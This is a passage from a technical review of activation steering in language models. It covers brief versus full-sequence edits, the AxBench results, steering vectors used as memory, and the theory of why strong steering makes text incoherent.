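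Hahami and colleagues then designed tests that the model couldn't pass just by being more inclined to answer "yes". They showed the model ten sentences, edited the tokens of only one, and had it complete a statement with the number of the edited sentence. They repeated this for each of the ten sentences, so that a preference for a particular number or sentence wouldn't help. With a strength of 5, the model was right 88 per cent of the time at layer 2 and 76 per cent at layer 3, compared with 10 per cent by chance. From layer 11 on, accuracy was at or below chance.

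In another test, they edited two sentences with different strengths and asked which edit was stronger. For strengths of 3 and 7, accuracy reached 83 per cent at layer 3, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Accuracy was higher when the strengths differed more, and fell to chance for edits in later layers. Later tokens therefore received some information about an edit's position and strength, at least when the edit was made early in the network.

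To see how this information travelled, Hahami and colleagues edited one of five sentences at layer 2 with a strength of 6, then checked which sentence gained the most attention from the final token in each attention head. In layer 3, it was the edited sentence every time for all 32 heads. Accuracy was between 67 and 97 per cent in layers 4 to 8 and averaged 37 per cent from layer 20 on, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A change in the edited tokens' keys would produce this pattern. But the researchers didn't disable any heads, so the measurement doesn't prove that the model's answer depended on the extra attention.

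The answer took more layers to form. When the logit lens was applied to the final token, the correct number ranked first in 28 per cent of cases at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20.

Hahami and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the edited and unedited states still pointed along the steering vector. This component shrank roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and the edited states became more similar to the unedited ones. They interpret this as the later layers recovering from the edit, which fits the correction that other researchers found at the edited position. On their account, a late edit fails because too few layers remain to turn it into an answer before it fades.

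The fading can't be the full explanation, because the correct answer emerged over the same layers in which the injected direction was disappearing. By then, the edit's effect no longer took the form of the injected vector. Dilution may also contribute to the failure of late edits, because Hahami and colleagues used the same range of strengths for unit vectors at every layer. Scaling the vector to the typical norm at each layer could show how much of the decline remains without dilution.

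## How long a brief edit shapes the text

Full-sequence steering edits every token position, so a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer take 600 edits. Brief steering edits only one position or a few. Even a single edit can affect the whole answer through the cache, though its influence may be too weak to matter after a sentence or two. There is some reason to expect the influence to last, because an instruction such as "answer politely" also enters the model only once, before the answer begins, and usually still applies at the end.

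### Replacing a prompt token with an edit

In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu worked out when an edit can have exactly the same effect as a prompt token. Suppose a user appends one token $p$, such as "politely", to a prompt that ended with token $t$. Later tokens can now attend to one more key and value. To replace $p$, an edit to $t$ would have to produce the same attention output without that extra key and value.

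Consider one attention head and a later token with query $Q$. Before normalisation, the attention weight of $t$ is $w_t=\exp(Q\cdot K_t/\sqrt{d_k})$, and $w_p$ is the corresponding weight of $p$. The head divides a weighted sum of values by the sum of the weights. Together, the two tokens contribute $w_tV_t+w_pV_p$ to the first sum and $w_t+w_p$ to the second. An edited $t$ contributes the same amounts on its own if its new weight and value are

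$$w_t' = w_t+w_p,\qquad V_t'=\frac{w_tV_t+w_pV_p}{w_t+w_p}$$

For example, suppose the values are single numbers and all the other tokens have a combined weight of 3 and an average value of 0. Token $t$ has weight 2 and value 1, and token $p$ has weight 1 and value 4. The head's output is $(2+4)/6 = 1$ with $p$ and $2/5 = 0.4$ without it. With $p$ still absent, giving $t$ a weight of 3 and a value of 2 brings the output back to $6/6 = 1$.

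The edit that achieves this adds the vector

$$r=\frac{w_p}{w_t+w_p}\,(h_p-h_t)+c\,z$$

to the state of $t$. The first term moves that state part of the way towards the state of $p$, which gives the right value but usually the wrong weight. The second term corrects the weight. It uses a direction $z$ that $W_V$ maps to zero, so adding $z$ changes the key and leaves the value alone. The number $c$ is chosen so that the attention score rises by $\log\big((w_t+w_p)/w_t\big)$ in total, which is 0.41 in the example. The construction works as long as some such $z$ affects the score. That should be easy to satisfy: if states have 4,096 numbers and values have 128, then $W_V$ maps at least 3,968 dimensions to zero.

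The theorem covers one attention head in one layer, for one query. It assumes that all other states stay constant, and it leaves out normalisation and the encoding of word order. In a running model, both the edit and the prompt token change the states of later tokens, so the two runs have different queries, keys and values from the next layer on.

Zhu and Zhu relaxed one assumption by considering the same $r$ with a different query. The match still holds if the change in the query is orthogonal to two directions, $K_p-K_t$ and $W_Kr$. The first condition preserves the ratio between the weights of $p$ and $t$, and the second preserves the factor by which the edit multiplies the weight of $t$. For a 128-dimensional query, the changes that meet both conditions form a space of at least 126 dimensions. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from this space.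 Each additional prompt token or edited position can add a condition, so using one vector at more positions can make the match more fragile.

In measurements on OLMo 3 7B that included normalisation and position encoding, the error was very small inside the set, grew with distance from it, and tended to be larger with more prompt tokens or more edited tokens.

A real layer has many heads, and the same edit has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads where each has its own matching edit but no single edit matches both. The best common edit they solved for in OLMo 3 7B agreed only partly with the ordinary difference of means, though the cosine similarity was positive at every layer they tested. The theorem thus makes it plausible that an early edit can act like a prompt, but it does not prove that a steering vector does.

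### Trading positions for strength

If brief steering edits fewer tokens, a stronger edit might make up for it. As long as attention weights stay the same, adding $\lambda v$ to a token changes a head's output by $\lambda W_Vv$ times the share of attention that the token receives. Editing a set $S$ of tokens adds up these contributions. To get the same total from a single token $j$ in the set, its strength has to be

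$$\beta=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}{w_j}$$

If one token receives a quarter of the attention and another receives three-quarters, editing only the first requires a strength of $4\lambda$, and editing only the second requires $\tfrac43\lambda$. If $k$ tokens receive equal attention, editing only one of them requires a strength of $k\lambda$.

The match is exact if $v$ leaves attention scores unchanged. Otherwise, the upper bound on the error is proportional to $|Q\cdot W_Kv|/\sqrt{d_k}$, the change in score from adding the vector once, and rises with the squares of the two strengths. Zhu and Zhu compared 128 edits at a strength of 0.1 with a single edit at various strengths. Of the strengths they tried, the one from the formula gave the smallest average error in the attention output.

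The formula also suggests that a single edit weakens relative to continuous steering as the text grows, because continuous steering adds another edited token at every step. An edit just strong enough to match it after 10 tokens is far too weak after 500. If a brief edit still affects the last line of a long answer, the tokens in between probably carry part of the effect, through their altered states or through the words themselves.

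### One to five tokens compared with a whole answer

Prefix Steering, the practical method, uses an existing steering vector instead of the constructed $r$, which depends on the particular prompt and query. It applies the vector from the last prompt token onwards and stops after a set number of positions. With a length of one, it edits only the last prompt token. With a length of five, it also edits the first four generated tokens. Full steering, as Zhu and Zhu use the term, starts at the same token but continues to the end of the answer, so it also leaves the earlier prompt tokens unedited.

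The experiments covered Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B on five tasks. Three of the tasks were about how the model answers: refusing harmful requests, replying positively to negative sentences, and replying politely to impolite ones. The sentiment vector, for example, was the mean state at the last token of 100 positive sentences minus the mean state at the last token of 100 negative ones, scaled to length 1.

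The other two tasks concerned format. In both, the model had to solve a MATH-500 mathematics problem and end with a separate line giving the result after the words "The answer is". One task required the result in a LaTeX box, the other in plain text. To make the vectors, Zhu and Zhu ran the same problems with and without the formatting instruction and took the difference between the mean states. The judge ignored any earlier use of the phrase and allowed no text after the final line. Since an answer could run to 4,096 tokens, this line might come long after the edit had ended.

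Editing only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy on MMLU-Pro or MATH-500. This held for ordinary addition and for COAST, a method that rotates each state to a chosen angle from the steering vector. On OLMo 3 7B, extending the edit beyond a short prefix improved safety a little but lowered accuracy more. The brief edits also worked on the formatting tasks, which shows that they affect text beyond the opening words.

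Full steering gave stronger control in some cases. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical results, so an instruction to box them is easy to follow, while an instruction to use plain text goes against that tendency.

The comparison depends on how well each method's strength was tuned. Zhu and Zhu used 50 separate examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered accuracy. But they tried only four strengths for addition, each ten times the last. If full steering works best at a strength between two of these, a finer search would narrow the gap.

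An edit can also be weakened gradually instead of stopped all at once. Tests on OLMo 3 7B covered linear decay, exponential decay and two methods that choose a new strength at each token. Some of these gave more control than editing only a short prefix, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. A fixed cutoff is simpler and did about as well overall.

### Steering towards a topic: AxBench

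Politeness and refusal are broad traits that a model can maintain once it has started. Mentioning a specific topic is harder, especially when the question is unrelated to it. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) tests this with hundreds of concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge or terms for biochemical compounds. The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work the concept into a useful answer. In the prompting baseline, the prompt includes an explicit request for the concept, such as to mention data structures while explaining how to make a cake.

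The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores, so it stays close to the lowest of the three. An answer that only partly mentions the concept but is otherwise perfect gets 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of $3/(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=1.5$. An answer that fully expresses the concept but is only partly relevant and fluent gets 2, 1 and 1, for an overall score of $3/(\tfrac12+1+1)=1.2$. Pushing the concept harder therefore raises the overall score only while the answer stays relevant and fluent.

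By this measure, the simple methods did much worse than prompting. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.075 and the difference of means scored 0.322. In May 2026, Bao and colleagues published trained vectors that close much of this gap while editing only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The table combines their results with earlier ones on the same benchmark. The methods in the last two rows share a training objective, which rewards the model for preferring an answer that contains the concept over one that doesn't.

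| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Difference of means, full sequence | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | – | 0.546 | – |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| Trained vector, full sequence | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The four-token vectors beat prompting on the smallest and largest models but not on Gemma 2 9B. They beat full-sequence vectors by a small margin on the two Gemma models and by a larger one on Qwen.

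Part of the progress comes from the training. Researchers usually fix the strength while they train a vector and then search for a better one, sampling hundreds of steered answers for every concept. Bao and colleagues train the strength and the direction together. This is delicate because the edit is a product, and one training step changes it by

$$\Delta(\alpha v)=(\Delta\alpha)\,v+\alpha\,(\Delta v)+(\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

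If one factor learns much faster than the other, it dominates the update or makes the edit grow out of control. An analysis of very wide networks implies that the two learning rates should scale inversely, so if one is doubled, the other should be halved. With a simpler training objective, joint training raised the score of full-sequence vectors on Gemma 2 2B from 0.663 to 0.736. Moving from the full sequence to four tokens added another 0.022.

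A smaller test with ten concepts per model shows how much the choice of positions matters. These results are for Qwen2.5 32B. The best concept score and the best overall score come from separate training settings.

| Edited positions | Concept | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt and generated tokens | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| All prompt tokens | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 1.24 | 1.08 |
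| First two and last two prompt tokens | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Editing the whole prompt made the concept most prominent in the answer but gave the lowest overall score. The prompts averaged only 13 tokens, however, so four edited tokens made up almost a third of an average prompt.

### What full-sequence steering costs in arithmetic

The difference between brief and full-sequence steering is far larger when the model has to calculate. Bao and colleagues tested the same vectors on tinyGSM8K, a reduced set of school arithmetic problems, and averaged the results over 50 concepts. Ranges in the table cover two training objectives.

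| Accuracy on tinyGSM8K (%) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Full sequence | 5.6–10.7 | 4.2–8.6 | 6.6–6.9 |
| Four prompt tokens | 50.3–50.5 | 66.8–68.4 | 78.2–79.2 |

Full-sequence steering lowered performance by 68 to 90 percentage points, and the four-token edits lowered it by 18 to 29. Prompting lowered it by 18 points on the smallest model and about 4 on the other two, so asking for an unrelated topic reduces performance somewhat even without steering.

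A steering method can also preserve accuracy by steering only weakly, which explains some of the four-token vectors' advantage on the Gemma models. The arithmetic prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, so the four edited tokens were a tiny part of each prompt. On these prompts, the four-token vectors had overall steering scores of 0.36 to 0.39 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for full-sequence vectors. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.49 to 0.58, compared with 0.64 to 0.75. Qwen2.5 32B provides the clearest evidence for brief steering, since the four-token vectors had both higher accuracy and higher steering scores there, at 1.04 to 1.08 compared with 0.75 to 0.90.

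Continuous steering keeps an advantage when the prompt opposes it. Bao and colleagues had another model rewrite instructions to tell the steered model to avoid the concept. Full-sequence vectors at full strength were the most resistant to these instructions, and prompting was the least. Reducing the full-sequence strength to 80 or 50 per cent did not remove the trade-off between resistance and accuracy, and the four-token vectors balanced the two better.

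### Whether ordinary vectors work at a few tokens

Bao and colleagues argue that a vector made for full-sequence use, including an ordinary difference of means, cannot simply be reused on the prompt alone, because the best direction differs between the two uses and someone still has to search for a suitable strength. Yet Prefix Steering works with ordinary differences of means applied at one to five tokens.

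Two differences in method help reconcile these findings. Zhu and Zhu search for a strength for each model and task, which is the step that Bao and colleagues wanted to avoid. They also record their averages at the last prompt token, where the edit begins. The differences of means on AxBench are instead computed from texts that include both the prompt and the answer, so they may partly reflect positions that a prompt-only edit never changes.

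The targets also differ. Sentiment, politeness and refusal are broad traits, and Bao and colleagues note that differences of means handle such traits more easily than specific content. On AxBench concepts, the method is weak even when applied to the full sequence, so a brief edit has little effect to preserve. Ordinary vectors can probably work when applied briefly for broad traits, given a suitable position and strength, while specific topics may need trained vectors. One could test which of these differences matters most by recording differences of means for the AxBench concepts at the last prompt token and retuning their strength.

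### Steering random tokens

Another way to make fewer edits is to spread them over the text. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability $q$. They made a unit-length steering vector from sparse-autoencoder features, tuned its strength while steering every token, and kept that strength as they lowered $q$.

On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity, so many of the edits were redundant. For fear and sadness, steering 70 per cent of the tokens kept over 75 per cent of the gain. This is weaker evidence of redundancy, because 70 per cent of the edits would produce about 70 per cent of the gain if every edit contributed equally.

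When Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B to reduce toxicity, steering a smaller share of tokens also did less damage to the text, as measured by both perplexity and repetition. The best strength tended to be higher when they steered fewer tokens, which is consistent with the formula for trading positions for strength.

They also found that random steering had a larger effect than a brief edit to the first 32 or 64 tokens of the prompt at the same value of $q$. For fear on Llama 3.1 8B with $q=0.5$, the gain was about twice as large. But the comparison is unfair to the brief edit, because a single random draw determines whether each text is edited at all. At $q=0.5$, half the texts receive no steering, which alone would halve the average effect.

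### Steering at paragraph breaks

Reasoning models write long solutions in short paragraphs, and the breaks between paragraphs are natural places for occasional edits. Many of the paragraphs begin with "Wait" and check a result that was already right. *VERS* (2026) describes a method for cutting such checks by adding a vector only at the paragraph breaks, which make up about 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens.

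The vector comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in words and the other turns a description back into a state. The method edits the descriptions at 35 places in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to start checking, replacing the predicted check with a prediction that the solution continues. At each place, the difference between the states rebuilt from the new and old descriptions gives a direction, and the steering vector is the average of these 35 directions. From the 256th generated token on, the program adds this vector, scaled to the length of the current state, at every paragraph break.

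Steering shortened answers by 45.8 per cent on the full GSM8K test and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On MATH-500, it shortened them by 31.3 per cent and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. Almost all of that loss came from harder problems. Accuracy did not change at the easiest of the five levels but fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. On competition problems, steering cut token use by only 14.1 per cent and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Random vectors of the same magnitude did not shorten the answers, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. The practical benefit is modest, however, because a prompt asking for concise solutions cut token use on GSM8K by 34.9 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

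The effect did not fade during an answer. In an earlier version of the test, steering removed at least 99 per cent of the detected doubts at every stage up to the 50th paragraph. This can't show how long one edit lasts, because steering made a new edit at every paragraph break.

Another experiment in *VERS* ran the model twice over the same text of 789 steered solutions (1.93 million tokens), once with the edits and once without. Immediately after an edit, the probability of the next token differed between the two runs by a median factor of 793. Everywhere else, the edits could affect the probability only through the cache. There the median ratio between the two runs was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

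In this setting, an edit seems to act mainly by changing how the next paragraph begins, and those words then shape the text that follows. The edit could still occasionally influence the text through the cache without noticeably changing the average. The preceding words nearly determine much of a mathematical solution, so most probabilities would barely change even if the cache affected a few important choices.

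### Steering vectors as memory

If an edit can stand in for an instruction, a program might store what a user said as a vector and add it in a later conversation. Jumle (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5 2B and 9B in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*. To store "I can't stand jazz music", the program runs a follow-up request with and without that sentence and averages the difference between the hidden states, without normalising it. It also stores a summary of the topic. In a new conversation, it adds the vector at three late layers, at every token, as long as the topic matches. The steering is therefore not brief, but the test is useful here because it shows what a constant vector can't replace.

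Storing facts in a vector failed almost completely. At best, 15 per cent of replies used a stored fact correctly and coherently, compared with 96 to 98 per cent when the fact was in the prompt. With a stronger edit, a model asked for the name of the user's dog repeated "Pepper" over and over. The vector also did not help models answer yes-or-no questions about the facts.

Jumle explains this by how attention uses a prompt. When a fact is in the prompt, each later token can retrieve it and use it in a way that suits the current question. A stored vector is an average over past tokens and adds the same thing everywhere, so it keeps only what doesn't depend on the question. For a fact, it keeps little more than the word to output. Hernandez and colleagues had more success with their edit for facts, which they applied to the state of a single name, before most of the layers, where later tokens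 could attend to it. So for facts, a brief edit in the right place may work better than adding the same vector throughout.

General preferences, such as being vegetarian, were preserved somewhat better. On a scale from −1 to 1, an edit at strength 1 moved the replies towards the user's preference by 0.20 on the 2B model and 0.11 on the 9B model, while stating the preference in the prompt moved them by 0.72 and 0.81. At strength 2, the main judge rated 61 per cent of the 2B model's replies and 41 per cent of the 9B model's as incoherent. The claim about preferences failed Jumle's preregistered test, though a panel of other judges was less strict about coherence and found clearer gains.

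A vector made from a stated dislike could move replies towards the disliked thing, depending on what was subtracted. Subtracting the state for "I'm a huge jazz fan" from the state for "I can't stand jazz music" gave a vector that moved replies away from the disliked thing. Subtracting the states for similar statements about other kinds of music instead gave one that moved replies towards it, with a shift of 0.38 on the smaller model and 0.37 on the larger one. The shared "can't stand" cancels in this second subtraction, leaving mostly the concept of jazz.

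### Cached states or generated words

Prefix Steering can put the right format on the last line of a long solution, hundreds of tokens after the edit. Either the cached states or the generated words could carry the effect that far. Zhu and Zhu name both possibilities and say their experiments do not distinguish between them.

For some behaviours, the generated words are probably enough to keep the behaviour going. In one example, an edit to the last prompt token makes the model begin with "Sorry", and a refusal follows. Once "Sorry" is in the text, any model is likely to go on refusing, whatever its cache contains. But the AxBench vectors that edited only the first four prompt tokens must have worked through the cache at the start, because those tokens come before the position that produces the answer's first token. After that, the generated words could have sustained the effect.

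A cache swap could separate the two explanations. The experimenter runs the same prompt with and without one brief edit and stops both runs before the final line of the solution, which gives a steered text and an unsteered text. The experimenter then processes the prompt followed by each text twice, once with the edit at its original position and once without it, to build two caches per text. The model continues from each of the four combinations of text and cache with no further edits.

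| Text so far | Cache built with the edit | Cache built without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| From the steered run | Brief steering as usual | Only the words can carry the effect |
| From the unsteered run | Only the cached states can carry the effect | No steering |

The outcome is the share of continuations that end in the requested format. If steered text leads to the format just as often with a clean cache, the words alone are enough to sustain the effect. If unsteered text takes on the format with an edited cache, the cached states alone are enough. Both could be enough on their own, or neither. Stopping the edit after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 generated tokens would show whether the effect depends less on the cache and more on the words as the text grows.

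Li changed a word and found most of the effect in the cache entries of later tokens, so the experimenter has to rebuild each cache in full.

Earlier work covers parts of this experiment. Huang and Liu swapped cache entries and changed the second digit of a number, but the effect only had to last for one token. *VERS* included a replay that corresponds to the top row of the table and found little difference between the two caches, but it measured token probabilities under repeated edits, not later behaviour after a single edit. The bottom-left cell would be the most informative for answer formats. A vector for plain answers might also reduce the LaTeX in the reasoning, and the model could then format its last line to match that text. Reasoning from an unsteered run would not have this change, so any remaining effect must come from the cache.

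## Why strong edits make text incoherent

When an edit has too little effect, making it stronger helps up to a point. Beyond that, the text becomes incoherent in a few recognisable ways.

Many failures are repetitions, often of a word tied to the concept, like the "Strategy:" and "Pepper" loops described earlier. Others contain hardly any words. In one example from *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), editing layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B at strength 3 on that study's own scale produced an answer that began with four repeated markers. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists other patterns, including repeated punctuation, placeholder fragments such as "…", and text that continues a format without adding content. A strongly steered model may also write text that fits the concept but is unrelated to the prompt.

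Simple rules catch only some of this incoherence. The detector in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) flags a text that is shorter than 20 characters, has the same word at least six times in a row, or has at least 21 identical characters in a row. It would flag "joy joy joy joy joy joy" but not "joy, joy, joy, joy, joy, joy", because the commas interrupt the run.

### How strength changes the next token

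Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived how the next-token distribution changes as $\alpha$ grows. They used a much simpler model than a real transformer, which is too complicated for exact results of this kind.

In the simplified setting, the vocabulary divides into concepts that share no tokens, such as lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept. Each next token $z$ has two possible probabilities, the higher one if the context belongs to the same concept as $z$ and the lower one otherwise. The model has no layers. Each context $c$ has its own freely trainable vector, and a matrix turns that vector into logits. The trained model matches the probabilities in the data exactly. The steering vector is the mean vector of a set $P$ of contexts with the target concept minus the mean vector of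 an equally large set $N$ without it.

Because the logits are linear in the context's vector, adding $\alpha v$ raises the logit of each token by $\alpha M(z)$, where

$$M(z)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{c\in P}\log p(z\mid c)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}\log p(z\mid c)$$

(The logits also shift by a constant that is the same for all tokens, which the softmax ignores.) The steered probability is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

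$M(z)$ is the token's gain per unit of strength. Under the assumptions above, it is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Differentiating the formula shows when a token's probability rises:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z\mid c)=M(z)-\bar M_\alpha$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average gain of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more probable as long as its gain is above this average. But a stronger edit shifts probability towards tokens with high gains, which raises the average. Most tokens therefore rise, peak and then fall. Only the tokens with the highest gain keep rising, and only those with the lowest gain fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it.

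Suppose a model is steered towards joy and has three ways to continue "I feel": "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic". Their logits before steering are 2, 1 and 0, and each unit of steering strength adds 0, 1 and 1.5 to these logits, respectively.

| Strength | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
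| 8 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

"Happy" has a gain of 1, above the average of 0.38 without steering, so it becomes more probable at first. The average reaches 1 at a strength of about 1.8. "Happy" peaks there, then loses probability to "ecstatic" as the strength increases further.

The values in the last column never fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept always increases with strength, roughly along an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). A score that measures only the concept would therefore keep improving between strengths of 4 and 8, even as the model's choice narrows to very few words.

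### What a small edit costs

To measure the damage to the model as a whole, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small strengths, steering increases it by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_{c}\pi_c\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big(M(Z)\big)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the frequency of context $c$ in the data and the variance is over next tokens $Z$ drawn from the unsteered model. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because the unsteered model already fits the data perfectly, and a small step away from a minimum costs almost nothing.

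In the example above, a strength of 0.1 raises the probability of a joyful word by 0.026 and the cross-entropy by 0.0015. A strength of 1 raises them by 0.28 and 0.17, so the increase in probability is about 11 times as large and the increase in cross-entropy about 110 times as large. A moderate edit can therefore change the output noticeably while doing little damage, but as the strength increases, the damage grows faster than the intended effect.

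The theorem is about the average over all the training text, so steering can still improve predictions on part of it, as the "weddings" vector did on sentences about weddings. A real model also doesn't fit its data perfectly, so its cross-entropy may not be lowest when the steering strength is exactly zero.

### What happens at very large strengths

In the simplified model, the logits grow without limit. A real transformer normalises its states, so its logits don't. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if a program adds a nonzero vector $v$ at every position, the logits at each position approach

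$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$$

as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The later blocks receive normalised inputs, so what they add to the residual stream stays bounded however large the edit is. The term $\alpha v$ has no such bound and eventually outweighs everything else in the stream. The final normalisation then removes its length and leaves only its direction. The prompt no longer has any influence.

This limit explains several of the failures. If the program also edits every generated token, the model chooses each token from the same distribution, whatever came before. Greedy decoding then repeats a single token, and random sampling produces the few words that $v$ favours in random order.

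An edit to the last prompt token alone has this effect only on the first generated token. Later positions start from unedited embeddings, and the keys and values they take from the edited token stay bounded because attention works on normalised states. A very strong edit can therefore ruin one token without necessarily ruining the rest, which is one reason applying an edit to fewer tokens can preserve coherence.

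### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these results on eleven real models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. For each concept, they computed a vector by taking the average state over 500 texts that expressed the concept and subtracting the average over 500 samples generated from an empty prompt. In the main tests, they left the vector unnormalised and added it at every prompt position in a middle layer.

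For each prompt, most of the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200 rose and then fell in probability as the strength increased, while a few kept rising. These tokens included "discomfort", "sadness" and "despair" for depression, and "cardiovascular" and "patients" for medicine. The same pattern appeared with vectors scaled to length 1, with edits to the last token only, and with just ten texts on each side of the difference.

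When the edit was in an early layer, the dominant tokens were less often related to the concept. At extreme strengths the unembedding acts on $v$ itself, so the reason may be that a vector from an early layer is not yet in a form that the unembedding maps to words related to the concept. Strong negative edits also failed to produce the concept's opposite. At a strength of −200, none of the dominant tokens examined were related to the concept.

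To estimate concept probability, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and used a judge model to classify whether the concept was present. Most of the resulting curves were S-shaped, and they were cleaner for joy than for lying. Some curves dipped because a hyphen or a full stop had become the most probable token, which the simplified theory does not predict. Others had an early bump because of how the judge labelled the text. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, moderate strengths produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge labelled as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed much of the bump.

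Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, matched the theory more closely. In every model, it rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. These tests support the predicted shapes of the curves, but the theory can't be used to predict the strength at which a particular model will start to fail.

### How one bad token leads to others

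The theory describes one token at a time, but a model writes hundreds, and each becomes part of the context for the next. Even if the chance of a bad token stayed at 1 per cent, a 100-token answer would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 300-token answer would have a 95 per cent chance.

In practice, the chance is unlikely to stay the same, because language models tend to continue a repetition that is already in the text, as the induction experiments showed. This adds to the edit's effect. In the example at a strength of 2, "happy" and "ecstatic" each have a probability of 0.42 at first. If each "ecstatic" in the recent text adds 1 to that word's logit, its probability rises to 0.67 after one occurrence, 0.84 after two and 0.94 after three, even though the edit's strength has not changed.

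The size of the boost is invented, but the feedback follows from how generation works. Because of this feedback, text can begin well and collapse later, so testing a single next token will underestimate how fragile a setting is. Removing the edit after a collapse may not help, since the repeated words are still in the context.

### Do strong edits fail because they create unfamiliar states?

A different explanation, common among researchers, is that a strong edit may push a state outside the range that occurs with real text, so that later layers have to process inputs that did not occur in training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states this as a hypothesis.

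Strong edits can make text incoherent even without later layers mishandling an unfamiliar state. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no later layers that could do this, yet a strong edit still concentrates its output on a few tokens. A model can therefore fixate on the concept's words simply because the intended effect is too strong.

An unfamiliar state isn't enough to cause incoherence either. A random vector should take a state at least as far from real ones as a steering vector of the same length, since the steering vector is a difference between averages of real states. Yet random vectors have much less effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with the Jacobian from the edited state to the output. For a random vector, about 86 to 94 per cent of the squared length falls in directions that this matrix maps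 to zero. The rest changes the output diffusely, without favouring any particular meaning, so classifiers that score the meaning of the text give almost the same result. A Jacobian describes only small changes, so this argument doesn't show that large random vectors are harmless, but the activation plateaus described earlier suggest that even fairly large ones do little harm in GPT-2.

That leaves the off-distribution explanation to account for failures unrelated to the concept, such as the stray punctuation. The experiments on plateaus and basins give it some support, because later layers respond differently to artificial states than to real ones. Strong edits probably fail both because they favour a few words too much and because they disturb computations unrelated to those words. Measuring how far a steered state lies from real ones and how much the output distribution has narrowed would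 help to separate the two causes.

### Inducing a trait damages text sooner than suppressing it

For small edits, the cross-entropy formula is symmetric, so adding a vector should raise cross-entropy as much as subtracting it does. At larger strengths, *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found a clear asymmetry between the two. The study used difference-of-means vectors for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, and added them without normalisation at every token of the answer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

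Strong enough edits reduced coherence whether they induced or suppressed a persona, but coherence collapsed at smaller strengths and more steeply when they induced one. This happened with all six personas in both models. Izawa and colleagues attribute the difference to the unusual kind of text that a strong persona requires. Suppressing a persona moves an answer back towards the model's normal style, so the result fits the idea that unfamiliar states make text incoherent. It would also fit the reweighting account if extreme personas depend on a smaller set of words than neutral answers do.

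Standard tests often didn't show the collapse. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5 per cent except with the hallucination persona, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly, but only after coherence had begun to fail. In Qwen, perplexity, computed with the unsteered model, rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence didn't change by similar amounts. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely.

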